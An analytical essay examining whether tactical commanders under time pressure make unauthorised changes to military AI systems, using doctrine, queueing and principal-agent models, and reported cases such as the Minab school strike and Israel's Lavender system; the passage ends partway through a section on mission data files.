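# Unauthorised changes to military AI by tactical commanders under time pressure, and whether they can be governed

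## What tactical commanders are said to do with military AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort sensor data, recommend targets and courses of action and, in some weapons, pick a target and attack it. Some of this software is for tactical commanders, the officers who direct units in contact with the enemy, such as a company, a battalion or a ship. China's People's Liberation Army, for example, has asked developers for decision-making models for battalion and company command, as Probasco, Burtell and colleagues noted in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (2024). Tactical commanders may have seconds or minutes to act, and an answer from their superiors can take longer.

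James Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argued that time pressure may lead tactical commanders to alter algorithms, ignore AI recommendations or launch countermeasures, in ways that clash with political leaders' aims. Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, supports this conjecture with a theoretical argument but no documented case. The conjecture covers several kinds of conduct, and distinguishing them requires some vocabulary from military doctrine.

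### Command and the room it leaves

Doctrine divides war into three levels, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Doctrine Audio Scripts* list as strategic, operational and tactical. At the strategic level, governments and their most senior officers decide what a war is for and what means to commit to it. At the operational level, commanders run campaigns, which link battles and movements to serve the strategy. At the tactical level, units fight the battles. The Australian Army Research Centre, however, treats the operational level as a product of complex modern operations, not a permanent feature of war.

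The chain of command runs through all three levels, from political leaders down to the officer at the front, and each link has only the authority granted by those above it. "Higher command" here means everyone who is above the tactical commander and sets the aims and limits of an operation. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Developing Command and Control* (2025) defines command as the authority vested in a member of the armed forces to direct, coordinate and control military forces. Authority is therefore granted to a person by other people, and an officer does not acquire it by having the password to a console.

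How much discretion subordinates have depends on the style of command. Under mission command, superiors state the aim and subordinates choose how to reach it. The UK Ministry of Defence (2022) calls this its "empowering command philosophy" and bases it on clear intent from commanders and freedom for subordinates. The commander's intent is a short statement of what the operation must achieve, such as "keep the bridge open until the convoy has crossed", and subordinates follow it when their orders no longer fit events. They must still stay within the rules of engagement, which are orders that state when, where and against whom a unit may use force.

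The loop in Johnson's title is the OODA loop, US Air Force colonel John Boyd's description of decision-making in combat as a cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. An air-defence crew, for example, sees a blip, works out what it probably is from its speed and the morning's reports, chooses whether to fire, and then fires or holds. The result is the next thing the crew observes. Many militaries took from Boyd the lesson that the faster side wins, but Johnson thinks they misread him and that Boyd cared most about orientation, the experience and context that give an observation its meaning. Boyd also held that higher levels of an organisation go through the loop more slowly, because they deal with more units and issues. He thought the faster cycles at lower levels had to fit within the slower cycles above them, and Johnson worries about officers who break that fit.

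### Advice and autonomy

An AI decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person who decides. Probasco and colleagues use the term only where a human uses AI to make a decision, which excludes the physical control of a weapon, such as guiding a missile in its last seconds of flight. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), Israel's Gospel decision-support system processes drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data to find buildings, tunnels and other structures to strike, and Israel maintains that a human operator must approve every strike.

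An autonomous weapon system needs no such approval for each target. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines it as a weapon that can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator after someone has switched it on. The Israeli Harpy, a munition that attacks radar transmitters, is one example. People set the limits of the attack before launch, and the weapon selects the target within those limits.

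The difference matters for Johnson's claim because he writes about "AI-ML" systems in general (ML is machine learning). An officer can ignore a recommendation from Gospel. With a weapon like Harpy, which makes no recommendations, the officer can only choose the settings before launch or, if the weapon allows it, use an override, which means rejecting or reversing what the machine is about to do. This supports Wood and colleagues' argument that criticisms of one type of military AI often don't apply to another.

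When air-defence software labels a drone hostile and an officer then decides whether to shoot, the software is giving advice. It becomes part of an autonomous weapon if it fires at whatever it has labelled hostile while the officer watches, ready to stop it. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the US definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A change of mode can therefore turn an advisory system into an autonomous weapon without any new hardware or code.

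### The three acts

Johnson writes that "tactical leaders may make unauthorized modifications to algorithms" when they are under pressure to decide faster. He gives two examples, which are that they may "reconfigure human-machine teaming" and "ignore AI-ML recommendations". He adds that these leaders may launch "cross-domain countermeasures in response to adversarial attacks". He fears that such actions could conflict directly with other parts of the organisation or contradict political leaders' aims.

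The first of these is algorithm modification, which covers more than rewriting code. Elsewhere in the article, Johnson counts the tasks people give an algorithm, the division of labour between it and its users, and its training data as parts of its configuration. For practical purposes, the definition also has to include settings. A unit in the field may never touch the training data, but it may well be able to change a setting, and that can alter what the system recommends or does just as a new model can. A modification is therefore any such change to a fielded system's settings, data, instructions, model or code.

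Ignoring a recommendation is different from modifying a system, although Johnson classes it as unauthorised modification. His classification makes sense if the division of labour is part of the configuration, because an officer who routinely disregards the machine has then in effect reconfigured the team. But rejecting a single recommendation leaves the system unchanged, so the next user gets the same output from the same input, whereas a changed setting persists, possibly for users who don't know about it. Rejecting a recommendation is also ordinarily within the officer's authority, and sometimes a duty, because a decision-support system exists to advise the person who decides. Johnson partly concedes this in a note to the same sentence, where he says that human judgment must interpret the algorithm's output. Ignoring the machine becomes unauthorised only where an order requires the officer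 to follow it, such as an order never to fire on a track that the system has labelled friendly.

A countermeasure is an action to stop or answer an attack, such as jamming, a cyber operation or weapons fire. A cross-domain countermeasure takes place in a different domain from the attack, as when a unit under electronic jamming replies with artillery. UK doctrine counts five domains (maritime, land, air, space, and cyber and electromagnetic). Johnson does not say what he means by an adversarial attack. In machine learning the phrase usually refers to inputs manipulated to fool a model, but he also uses it for jamming and hacking of communications. In his sentence, "unauthorised" describes only the modifications, not the countermeasures. Of the three acts, this one is the least connected to AI, since an officer can retaliate without permission in a war without AI.

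### What the claim rests on

Johnson reaches his conclusion by inference. He argues that AI systems trained on past data become unreliable when the war changes, so officers at the front will have to judge, in real time, whether and how far to reconfigure them. That burden is probably too heavy for them, and the two-way communication that would help may fail, because an enemy jams it or because generals with better screens start to run the battle from afar. Officers acting alone and in a hurry then do what seems right locally.

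The start of this chain is well supported. Probasco and colleagues also argue that AI can fail in unfamiliar settings, and they cite civilian models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well but began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. But Johnson supports the end of the chain with no experiment, interview or incident in which a tactical commander altered an AI system without permission. He also treats the OODA loop as a helpful analogy, not a rigorously tested model.

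Johnson's historical cases involve older technology, and none shows a commander making an unauthorised change to a system. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov rejected a false missile warning from an automated system that had mistaken reflected light for a missile. Johnson approves of this override and fears that such overrides will become rarer. In 2003 an automated Patriot air-defence missile system misidentified a friendly aircraft, its operators failed to correct the error, and a US F-18 pilot died. If anything, the crew deferred too much to the system. In 2009 the interference came from the enemy, when Shiite militia fighters used off-the-shelf software to tap the unsecured video feed of US Predator drones.

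Johnson's own sources conflict with his prediction of one of the three acts, that officers under pressure will ignore their machines. He cites research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, and reports that people defer to machines more as time pressure and stress increase. Both responses could occur, in different officers or in the same officer with different systems, but Johnson does not say when to expect each.

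The Washington think tank CSIS published a shorter version of the article, which repeats the claim in nearly the same words, with the same "may", and adds no new evidence. Johnson describes the larger task as developing a "theory-driven hypothesis" to guide the study of data, which is a fair label for the claim. The lack of public cases does not refute it. Wood and colleagues warn that much about military AI is secret or only partly public, and an officer who had quietly changed a setting would have little reason to disclose it.

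### Authorised, unauthorised, unregulated

Johnson does not define "unauthorized", though much depends on the word. In an invented example, an air-defence system scores its confidence, from 0 to 100, that each track is a hostile drone, and labels as hostile any track that scores 90 or more. During a raid, the officer in charge lowers the threshold to 70. An attacking drone that scores 78, which would have gone unlabelled before, is now labelled hostile, but so is a friendly drone that scores 72. The officer has accepted more false alarms to miss fewer attackers.

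Suppose first that the brigade's orders allow the officer to set the figure anywhere between 60 and 95 during an attack. The change is then authorised, even if it turns out to be a mistake and brings down the friendly drone. Authorisation depends on the orders, not on which settings the software lets the officer change. The software company Palantir, for example, advertises that users of its MetaConstellation platform can define their own triggers for alerts, but an officer would still need authority from higher command to change one.

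Now suppose that the brigade fixed the figure at 90 last week, after a near miss with a friendly drone, and forbade anyone to lower it. The same change is then unauthorised. It is also unauthorised if the orders allow a lower figure with the battalion's permission and the officer asks, hears nothing and goes ahead. The US directive on autonomous weapons has a rule of this second type, which requires senior commanders to prevent certain modifications that lack specific approval. Authority can also change quickly. An officer whose permission lapsed when the raid ended is acting without authority a minute later. So is one whose radio was dead when the new order went out, although few would blame the second officer.

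In the third version, nobody has thought about the threshold. The orders cover when to open fire but not the software, so lowering the threshold is unregulated, meaning that no rule permits or forbids it. This is the least stable of the three categories, because officers can interpret the lack of a rule differently. An officer trained in mission command will say that it leaves the choice to the person on the spot, as long as the choice serves the intent, while a more cautious superior will say that the officer should have asked. Doctrine does not settle the disagreement, because the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Doctrine* defines doctrine as authoritative advice that "requires judgement in application". An unregulated change of setting can still lead to an unauthorised shot, for example if the rules of engagement require positive identification before firing and a score of 72 falls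 short of that.

The example also shows that acting without authority is different from acting against the aims of political leaders, a distinction Johnson does not make. The officer might disobey the brigade and save the convoy that the whole operation was meant to protect, or stay within the permitted range and cause a crisis for the government by shooting down a neutral country's drone. A rule about who may change the figure deals with unauthorised action, but only indirectly with action against political aims.

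Higher command has four ways to govern changes to that setting. It can define the officer's authority in advance, as the brigade did with its range of 60 to 95. It can require approval for changes. It can have engineers build technical limits into the system, so that the officer cannot set the figure below 90. Or it can hold the officer accountable afterwards, through logs, an investigation and, if need be, punishment. Only the technical limit stops an officer whom no order covers, but it does little about an officer who leaves the settings alone and disregards the system's recommendations.

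## Why permission can arrive too late

A rule that requires permission works only if the answer arrives while the officer can still use it. Suppose the air-defence officer from the earlier example needs the brigade's permission to lower the threshold below 90, and a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour appears on radar 15 kilometres away. It will arrive in five minutes. In that time the officer must notice that the software is not labelling the drone as hostile, send a request and receive a reply. Even a correct reply is useless to the unit if it arrives after six minutes.

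Before a change can be approved, the request has to reach the brigade, which takes seconds over a working link and may never happen over a jammed one. Someone there then has to get to it, perhaps after dealing with other requests, and examine it. A better radio shortens only the transmission. AI can shorten the examination, but it can also add to the number of requests waiting.

### The pace of the campaign against Iran

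The US used AI for high-speed targeting in Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (CSIS) reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Maven, a decision-support system built around Palantir's software, combines drone video, satellite images and other intelligence on one map, marks possible targets and proposes aircraft or weapons to strike them. A user can then order the strike from the same screen. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 14 an hour.

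It is less clear how far this exceeds earlier wars. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, described it as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The 2003 assault also predates Maven, so the two comparisons can't both describe the same thing. CSIS also cites an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting cell of about 20 people, using Maven, matched the performance of a 2003 cell with more than 2,000.

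These figures show how many targets were struck, but not how many requests for permission were sent, how long the answers took, or whether one signature covered a single target or a list of hundreds. A large headquarters also directed the campaign, whereas Johnson's conjecture is about officers in contact with the enemy.

One official document suggests that getting people to agree is now the slow step in targeting. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that the department's AI and data systems had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Stanley also reported that the time needed to synchronise targeting across Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. Stanley defines neither measure, so this reading assumes that the first covers finding a target in the data and the second covers getting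 several headquarters to agree on what to do about it.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

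The Pentagon had still not published its own inquiry by late October, but several accounts from officials agree on how the error began. The school had once stood inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It was walled off from the compound at some point between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). US records still listed the site as military. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that, according to officials familiar with the inquiry, some analysts had noticed the change but it never reached the main targeting database. Central Command then drew up the strike coordinates from outdated information.

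Senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date, according to sources quoted in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The warnings were hard to miss, since the Pentagon's target-development software displayed them, as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) noted.

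AI's part in the strike remains unsettled. Klare reports that officials told the *New York Times* in March that the mistake was unlikely to have come from new technology, and called it "human error in wartime". In the autumn, Bloomberg published a different account from people involved in the internal review. According to EconoTimes' summary, they said that Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. Both accounts could be true, because software that reads a wrong record will pass the error on. But neither shows that the school would have been spared if people had compiled the list by hand from the same database.

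Minab is therefore a documented strike in which AI was reportedly used, but it is not an example of what Johnson predicts. No public account describes a tactical commander altering Maven or attacking without permission. Senior commanders, the kind who would receive a tactical commander's request, reportedly set the warnings aside. The case supports the premise that haste leads officers to skip checks, and it weakens the hope that decisions passed upwards will get a more careful look.

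Careful review also needs staff. Bloomberg reported that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the school before the strike, and linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. An official told The Intercept (2026) that Central Command's civilian-harm team has shrunk from ten people to one, and a backlog of cases is likely to last several years.

### A queue for permission

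A simple model shows what happens when requests grow faster than the capacity to answer them. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and no headquarters supplied data for it. One officer at the brigade handles all requests and, when busy, answers m = 12 an hour, or one every five minutes on average. Requests arrive at an average rate of a per hour. Under standard assumptions from queueing theory, the chance that a unit has its answer within t hours is

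1 − exp(−(m − a)t)

where exp is the exponential function. The quantity that matters is m − a, the officer's spare capacity. For the drone that arrives in five minutes, t is 1/12.

| Requests per hour (a) | Average approval time | Chance of an answer within five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 minutes | 39% |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 15% |
| 11 | 60 minutes | 8% |

Delay grows faster than the workload. Going from 10 requests an hour to 11 adds 10% to the load but doubles the average wait, because requests arrive in bunches and an officer with little slack takes a long time to clear each bunch. At 12 or more an hour, the queue keeps growing and the formula no longer applies. Even when the officer is idle, a new request has only a 63% chance of an answer within five minutes, because the examination itself takes time.

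Now suppose the brigade's units receive software that spots more drones and suggests more changes of setting. Even if every suggestion is good, the extra requests make units wait longer for permission. If requests rise from 6 to 10 an hour and the brigade still has one officer to answer them, the chance of a timely answer falls from 39% to 15%.

The model assumes that requests arrive independently and at a steady average rate, and that handling times vary widely, with many short cases and a few very long ones. The officer takes requests in order of arrival, no unit gives up, and the queue has been running long enough to settle. A real brigade could reduce delays by putting urgent requests first or adding a second officer. But the model probably understates delays by assuming independence, because a raid threatens several units at once and their requests arrive together, when there is least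 time to answer them.

### When waiting stops paying

The unit's commander can wait for the answer or act without it. Let p be the chance that permission comes in time, B the benefit of acting in time, q the chance that superiors detect an unauthorised act, and S the penalty if they do. Waiting is worth pB on average, because the commander gets the benefit only if permission arrives. Acting at once is worth B − qS. A purely self-interested commander therefore deviates when

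(1 − p)B > qS

The left side is what the commander expects to lose by waiting, and the right side is the expected penalty. With B = 10, q = 0.5 and S = 8, the expected penalty is 4. If p is 0.39, as in the first row of the table, the commander expects to lose 6.1 by waiting, so deviating is the better choice. If p is 0.7, the expected loss falls to 3 and waiting is better. The break-even point is p = 0.6, which the brigade's officer would reach only if requests fell to about one an hour. These values of p are also on the high side, because they give the chance of getting an answer, and the answer may be no.

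Higher command can change the result by answering faster, detecting more unauthorised changes or punishing them more severely. The last two options have a drawback that the formula does not include. If they make the commander wait for permission that the brigade would have given, they delay a change the brigade wanted, and the drone gets through.

The model leaves out most of what officers would say about such a choice. Duty and loyalty can stop a commander from deviating when it would be advantageous, but they can also encourage it, since a commander has a duty to protect the unit. The formula also treats the commander as certain to be right and leaves out harm to anyone else. Suppose that acting in haste has a one-in-ten chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft, which the brigade's check would have prevented, and that the commander gives such a loss a weight of 30. The expected harm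 is 3, which raises the total cost of acting to 7. Waiting is then the better choice even at p = 0.39, but only if the commander cares about the people in the aircraft.

Economists and political scientists study such choices using principal-agent theory, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who knows more about it and may want something different. In *Armed Servants* (2003), the political scientist Peter Feaver applied the theory to US civilian leaders and their armed forces. In his terms, the military "works" when it does what civilians want and "shirks" when it does something else, which can include fighting harder than civilians want. Whether it shirks depends on how far its preferences differ from theirs, how closely they monitor it and whether it expects punishment. Monitoring and punishment correspond to q and S.

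Feaver wrote mainly about presidents and senior officers, so applying the theory to a company commander is an extrapolation. Feaver's agents shirk largely because they disagree with their principals. In the drone example, the commander and the brigade want the same thing, but delay still gives the commander a reason to deviate. Choosing loyal officers or explaining the brigade's intent better would not remove that reason.

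In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. A superior who has had no time to study a proposal will often accept the subordinate's recommendation if their interests are close enough. Aghion and Tirole say that overload and urgency increase a subordinate's real authority, and the brigade's officer faces both. With 11 requests an hour and drones in the air, the officer may start to approve requests after a glance. The commander in the field then controls the threshold in practice, even though the officer has formally approved each change, and the result may be no safer than an unauthorised change.

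### What deadlines do to judgement

Experiments on simple decisions support the idea that people judge less accurately at a glance. Richard Heitz's review *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (2014) covers more than a century of such research. Participants generally make more mistakes when experimenters push them to answer faster. A common explanation is that people collect evidence until they have enough to decide, and settle for less evidence under a deadline.

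Suppose that each look at a radar track gives the right classification 70% of the time, independently of the other looks, and that the officer goes with the majority. The officer is then right 78% of the time with three looks, 84% with five and 90% with nine. A deadline that cuts nine looks to three more than doubles the error rate, from 10% to 22%. Cutting five looks to three raises it less, from 16% to 22%, so some haste adds little error. If all the looks draw on the same faulty record, as at Minab, the errors are no longer independent and further looks at that record don't help.

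Most of these experiments involve choices that take a few seconds at most, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving, and the volunteers lack the experience of officers in combat. The psychologist Gary Klein studied commanders of fire crews and found that they usually recognised a situation as familiar and took the first course of action that seemed workable, without comparing options. The results were often good. Quick judgement can therefore be sound when the situation resembles earlier ones, but that resemblance is weakest in the case that worries Johnson, where the war has changed and the AI system's training data no longer fit it.

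Deadlines also affect the person who gives permission. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* cites reports from Gaza that people made some AI-supported targeting decisions in as little as 20 seconds, in practice checking only that the target was male. An officer who took 20 seconds over each request could answer 180 an hour, which would practically eliminate the queue in the model, but requiring permission would then lose most of its purpose. Automation bias makes such quick approvals even easier to give. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

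### Whether AI gives the time back

One objection is that AI could also speed up permission, since armed forces buy it to save time. Drew Cukor, the first director of the project that produced Maven, says that before such software, analysts spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software gathers the data, a reviewer can spend longer judging a request and still answer sooner. Stanley adds that Maven gives everyone from the forward operator to the president the same picture, so a commander should have much less to explain when making a request.

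The queue model allows for this, because AI can raise m as well as a. If it doubles both, to 24 answers and 12 requests an hour, the chance of an answer within five minutes rises from 39% to 63%. But if requests double and the software cuts the officer's work on each one only from five minutes to four, the officer answers 15 an hour instead of 12, and the chance of a timely answer falls to 22%. The objection therefore holds where AI speeds up approval enough to keep spare capacity from shrinking. Most of the public figures on speed concern finding targets and assigning weapons to them, the steps that generate requests. On the approval side, Central Command has expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence since Minab, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

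There is less evidence for small units. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype from the US Military Academy at West Point that lets a tactical leader rehearse a plan in simulation and is meant to recommend better ones. The tool is required to return results within six hours, roughly the time that squads and platoons have for planning. That is far too slow when a drone is five minutes away, but a leader who rehearses the raid beforehand may see the need for a lower threshold and ask for it while there is still time. The study that would measure whether the tool eases the burden on leaders has not yet taken place.

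The enemy can also use up the time AI saves. Corbett expects decision timelines to shrink as AI comes to drive decisions on both sides. If the drone in the example arrived in two minutes, the chance of a timely answer when six requests come in an hour would drop from 39% to 18%. To restore the 39% chance, the brigade's officer would have to be able to answer 21 requests an hour instead of 12.

An army can also respond to slow decisions by changing who makes them. Russia's Svod system combines data from drones and other sensors for commanders and forward units. Project Ploughshares reports that one motive for the system was Russian officers' failure to decide in time during individual engagements. Svod is meant to let lower-level units respond faster, and it is less centralised than some systems the United States and its allies have tried to build.

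## Changing a fielded AI system: what a unit can alter and what follows

An officer who stops waiting for the brigade's answer and acts alone can change only what is within the unit's reach. Switching modes takes a second, but writing new code requires programmers. The table lists seven layers of a fielded system, roughly from the easiest to change to the hardest. Public documents show who decides on some of them, such as the data in electronic-warfare equipment. Armed forces publish little about others, such as thresholds, so the table gives the most likely arrangement for those.

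| Layer | What a change does | Who usually holds permission | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating mode | Shifts the decision to fire between operator and machine | Ship's captain or battery commander, within standing orders | The crew, at once |
| Confidence threshold | Makes the system flag more objects or fewer | The commander, or the headquarters above | Anyone who opens the settings; others see only more or fewer alerts |
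| Target categories and zones | Adds or removes kinds of object, or places to search | The headquarters that plans the operation | For zones, anyone who shares the map; for categories, few people |
| Input data | Changes what the system recognises, with the same software | A central office prepares the data and the unit loads it | Specialists who compare file versions |
| Instructions to a language model or agent | Changes what it looks for, reports or does | Often anyone with an account | Often only the person who wrote them |
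| Retraining | Changes the model's response to every input | The developer or a central data team | People who track model versions |
| Code | Can change anything, including the limits on other layers | The developer, under a programme office | Developers; users may see new features |

### Who fires: the operating mode

The operating mode determines whether the machine waits for a person. Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system for ships, goes from detection to engagement in seconds, according to NAVSEA, the Navy's ship-building and maintenance command. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, says that Aegis and the Army's Patriot have an automatic mode, which the crew only supervises, for raids too large for operators to handle. Both systems can return quickly to human control, which Work thinks is especially important when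 friendly aircraft are nearby.

Captains have discretion over how their ships respond. *Battle Orders*, a presentation from a US Navy command course, advises them to write down how much latitude the tactical action officer has to release weapons. This watch officer is responsible for the ship's weapons in the captain's absence, according to the Navy training text *Detect to Engage Sequence*. The presentation also recommends pre-planned responses, which help a crew ready its weapons when a calm situation suddenly turns into combat. Crews can also adjust the combat system's automated reactions to threats. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification for ships' combat-system manuals, describes how they do this by manually entering "doctrine", which here means rules stored in the system.

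Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, says that standard operating procedure in peacetime is to make Aegis wait for an operator's permission. Montgomery, a US Navy commander, illustrates the danger with a fictional scene. A destroyer with its launchers disabled by a safety switch is sailing near a reef that China has fortified when supersonic missiles appear. The crew has less than five seconds left when it sounds the alarm, and the missiles hit the ship. Montgomery concludes that policymakers who insist on human judgement rely on outdated assumptions about how much time there will be.

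Captains are authorised to choose these settings within the orders they receive. The settings are also a precedent from older technology, since Aegis has had automatic functions since the 1980s, long before current machine learning. A captain who switched to automatic mode against the fleet's orders would be doing what Johnson predicts. Montgomery has the opposite worry, that a crew will keep to the approved setting until it is too late.

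### How sure is sure enough: the threshold

The air-defence officer who lowered the threshold could expect fewer misses and more false alarms, but the size of each effect is hard to guess. In an invented example, a system observes 100 real targets and 9,900 other objects. Lowering the threshold raises the share of targets it finds from 60% to 90%, and the share of other objects it wrongly flags from 0.2% to 2%.

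| | Strict setting | Looser setting |
|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly flagged | 60 | 90 |
| Other objects wrongly flagged | about 20 | 198 |
| All flags | about 80 | 288 |
| Precision | 75% | 31% |

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 60/80 at the strict setting and 90/288 at the looser one. The looser setting's 2% false-alarm rate produces about 198 false flags because it applies to 9,900 non-targets, which outnumber the targets 99 to 1. Compared with the strict setting, it finds 30 more targets but raises about 178 more false flags, or about six for each additional target.

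It also makes more work for anyone who checks the flags. At two minutes each, 80 flags take 2 hours 40 minutes and 288 take more than nine and a half hours. If the checker has to finish in the original time, they have 33 seconds for each flag.

Precision also depends on what share of the objects are real targets. If 1,000 of the 10,000 objects were real targets, as might happen in a massed attack, the looser setting would flag 900 correctly and 180 wrongly, for a precision of 83%. A commander who judged the setting by its performance that day would greatly overestimate its precision on a day with fewer targets. For the same reason, a score of 70 doesn't mean the object has a 70% chance of being hostile, unless engineers have checked the scores against results in similar conditions.

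Changing one number can therefore amount to changing the rules of engagement. Suppose the rules let a unit fire at anything it has positively identified as hostile, and the unit treats a flag from the system as identification. At the strict setting it fires at three real targets for every wrong one, but at the looser setting it fires at more than two wrong targets for every real one. The same rules now allow it to fire at 288 objects instead of 80. A commander who asked in writing to accept that many mistakes would probably be refused, or at least questioned.

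How far the threshold acts as a rule depends on how carefully people check what the system flags before the weapon fires. If they examine each flag properly, they can catch most of the mistakes, and a looser threshold mainly takes up more of their time. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* recommends that analysts corroborate a model's identification with other intelligence, such as phone signals or human sources, unless its certainty is close to 100%, and preferably even then. In automatic mode nobody does this, and the threshold alone determines which objects the weapon may attack. Prengaman, writing for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, recounts NATO studies of such a design, a ship-defence system whose missile would operate under "automated rules of engagement defined by doctrine".

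In *AI on the Frontline*, the Cornell University political scientist Kreps (2025) proposes a graded version, in which high confidence could authorise immediate action, medium confidence would require human review and low confidence would mean collecting more information. Lowering the threshold between medium and high would remove human review for every object scored between the old threshold and the new one. Kreps wants all services and allies to use the same thresholds, but NATO officials at the Sigonella air station have acknowledged that member states currently apply different ones.

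### What counts as a target, and where

Changing the target categories or zones alters what the system looks for, whatever its threshold. The US has reportedly restricted autonomous weapons by both target and area. The weapon compares what it detects with a library of approved targets and does not attack anything outside the library. Planners also limit where and for how long it may search.

In the years after the 1991 Gulf War, US developers built LOCAAS, a small flying munition that could search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) for missile launchers and destroy any that matched its target library. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to Work, Pentagon leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially if the search area grew or the mission lasted longer.

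In the invented example, enlarging the search area can lower precision even if the threshold stays the same. Suppose an officer doubles the zone and the new half contains another 10,000 objects but no targets. At the strict setting, the system still finds 60 targets but raises about 40 false flags instead of 20, so precision falls from 75% to 60%. Broadening a category can also add false flags. If "military vehicle" comes to include pickup trucks, the system may recognise pickups perfectly and still flag a farmer's truck.

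The line between using such a system and modifying it can be unclear. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, opens with an imagined operations centre where a model has flagged an odd formation of armoured vehicles. The soldiers suspect a feint, or an attempt to protect something valuable nearby. They adjust the model's parameters so it also searches for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support either explanation. Pfaff presents this as good staff work, and for an intelligence question it probably is. The same adjustment to a system that nominates targets could change what the unit attacks.

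### The reports about Lavender

The most detailed public account of people changing a threshold in war comes from Gaza. In +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), six Israeli intelligence officers described a system, Lavender, that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Officers reportedly set the score above which the military could mark a person for attack, according to Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024). The organisation believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses positive-unlabelled learning. Engineers supply data about people the military already suspects, but no confirmed examples of innocent people, and the algorithm searches the rest of the population for people who resemble the suspects.

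One senior officer, identified only as B., told the magazine that on days when too few people scored highly enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold". B. said that superiors constantly demanded more targets and shouted as they did so. The definition of a Hamas operative also changed. An officer quoted in *‘The machine did it coldly’* (McKernan and Davies, 2024) said that the number of potential targets, which peaked at 37,000, depended on "where you set the bar" for calling someone a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, the system identified police officers and civil-defence workers as targets, though this officer thought they posed little danger to soldiers.

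+972 Magazine's sources said the army approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90% had links to Hamas. That figure applies only to the threshold and definition in force when they drew the sample. Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble known militants less closely, so a larger share of the added names is likely to be wrong, as precision fell in the invented example.

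Two of the officers also said that in the early weeks they had permission to kill 15 or 20 civilians in an air strike on a low-ranking militant. This is a different kind of limit, because it belongs to the rules for using force and changing it alters nothing in Lavender. But the effects of the two limits compound, because a wrong name on the list then exposed a whole household to attack.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny most of this. In a reply that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), they called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people they may attack. They said they use no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one, that analysts must examine each target independently, and that their legal policy did not change during the war. Human Rights Watch could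 not document when and where the IDF used such tools.

In this reported use of AI, it is unclear whether the changes were authorised. If the officers' account is accurate, superiors pressed for a lower threshold and the people who lowered it complied. That looks closer to authorised or tolerated conduct than to the defiance in Johnson's conjecture. The public accounts do not establish who set the threshold on a given day or whether an order limited it. The officers were also selecting targets for air strikes, not commanding units in contact with the enemy.

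### New data for the same software

Mission data files help military aircraft identify enemy radars. Weichel's *ACC command team gets inside look at Air Force’s EMSO wing* describes them as digital libraries for recognising and countering threats. If the enemy changes a radar's signal, an aircraft with an old file may not recognise the radar, even though its software is working. A targeting system that uses outdated records has the same weakness, as the strike on the school in Minab showed.

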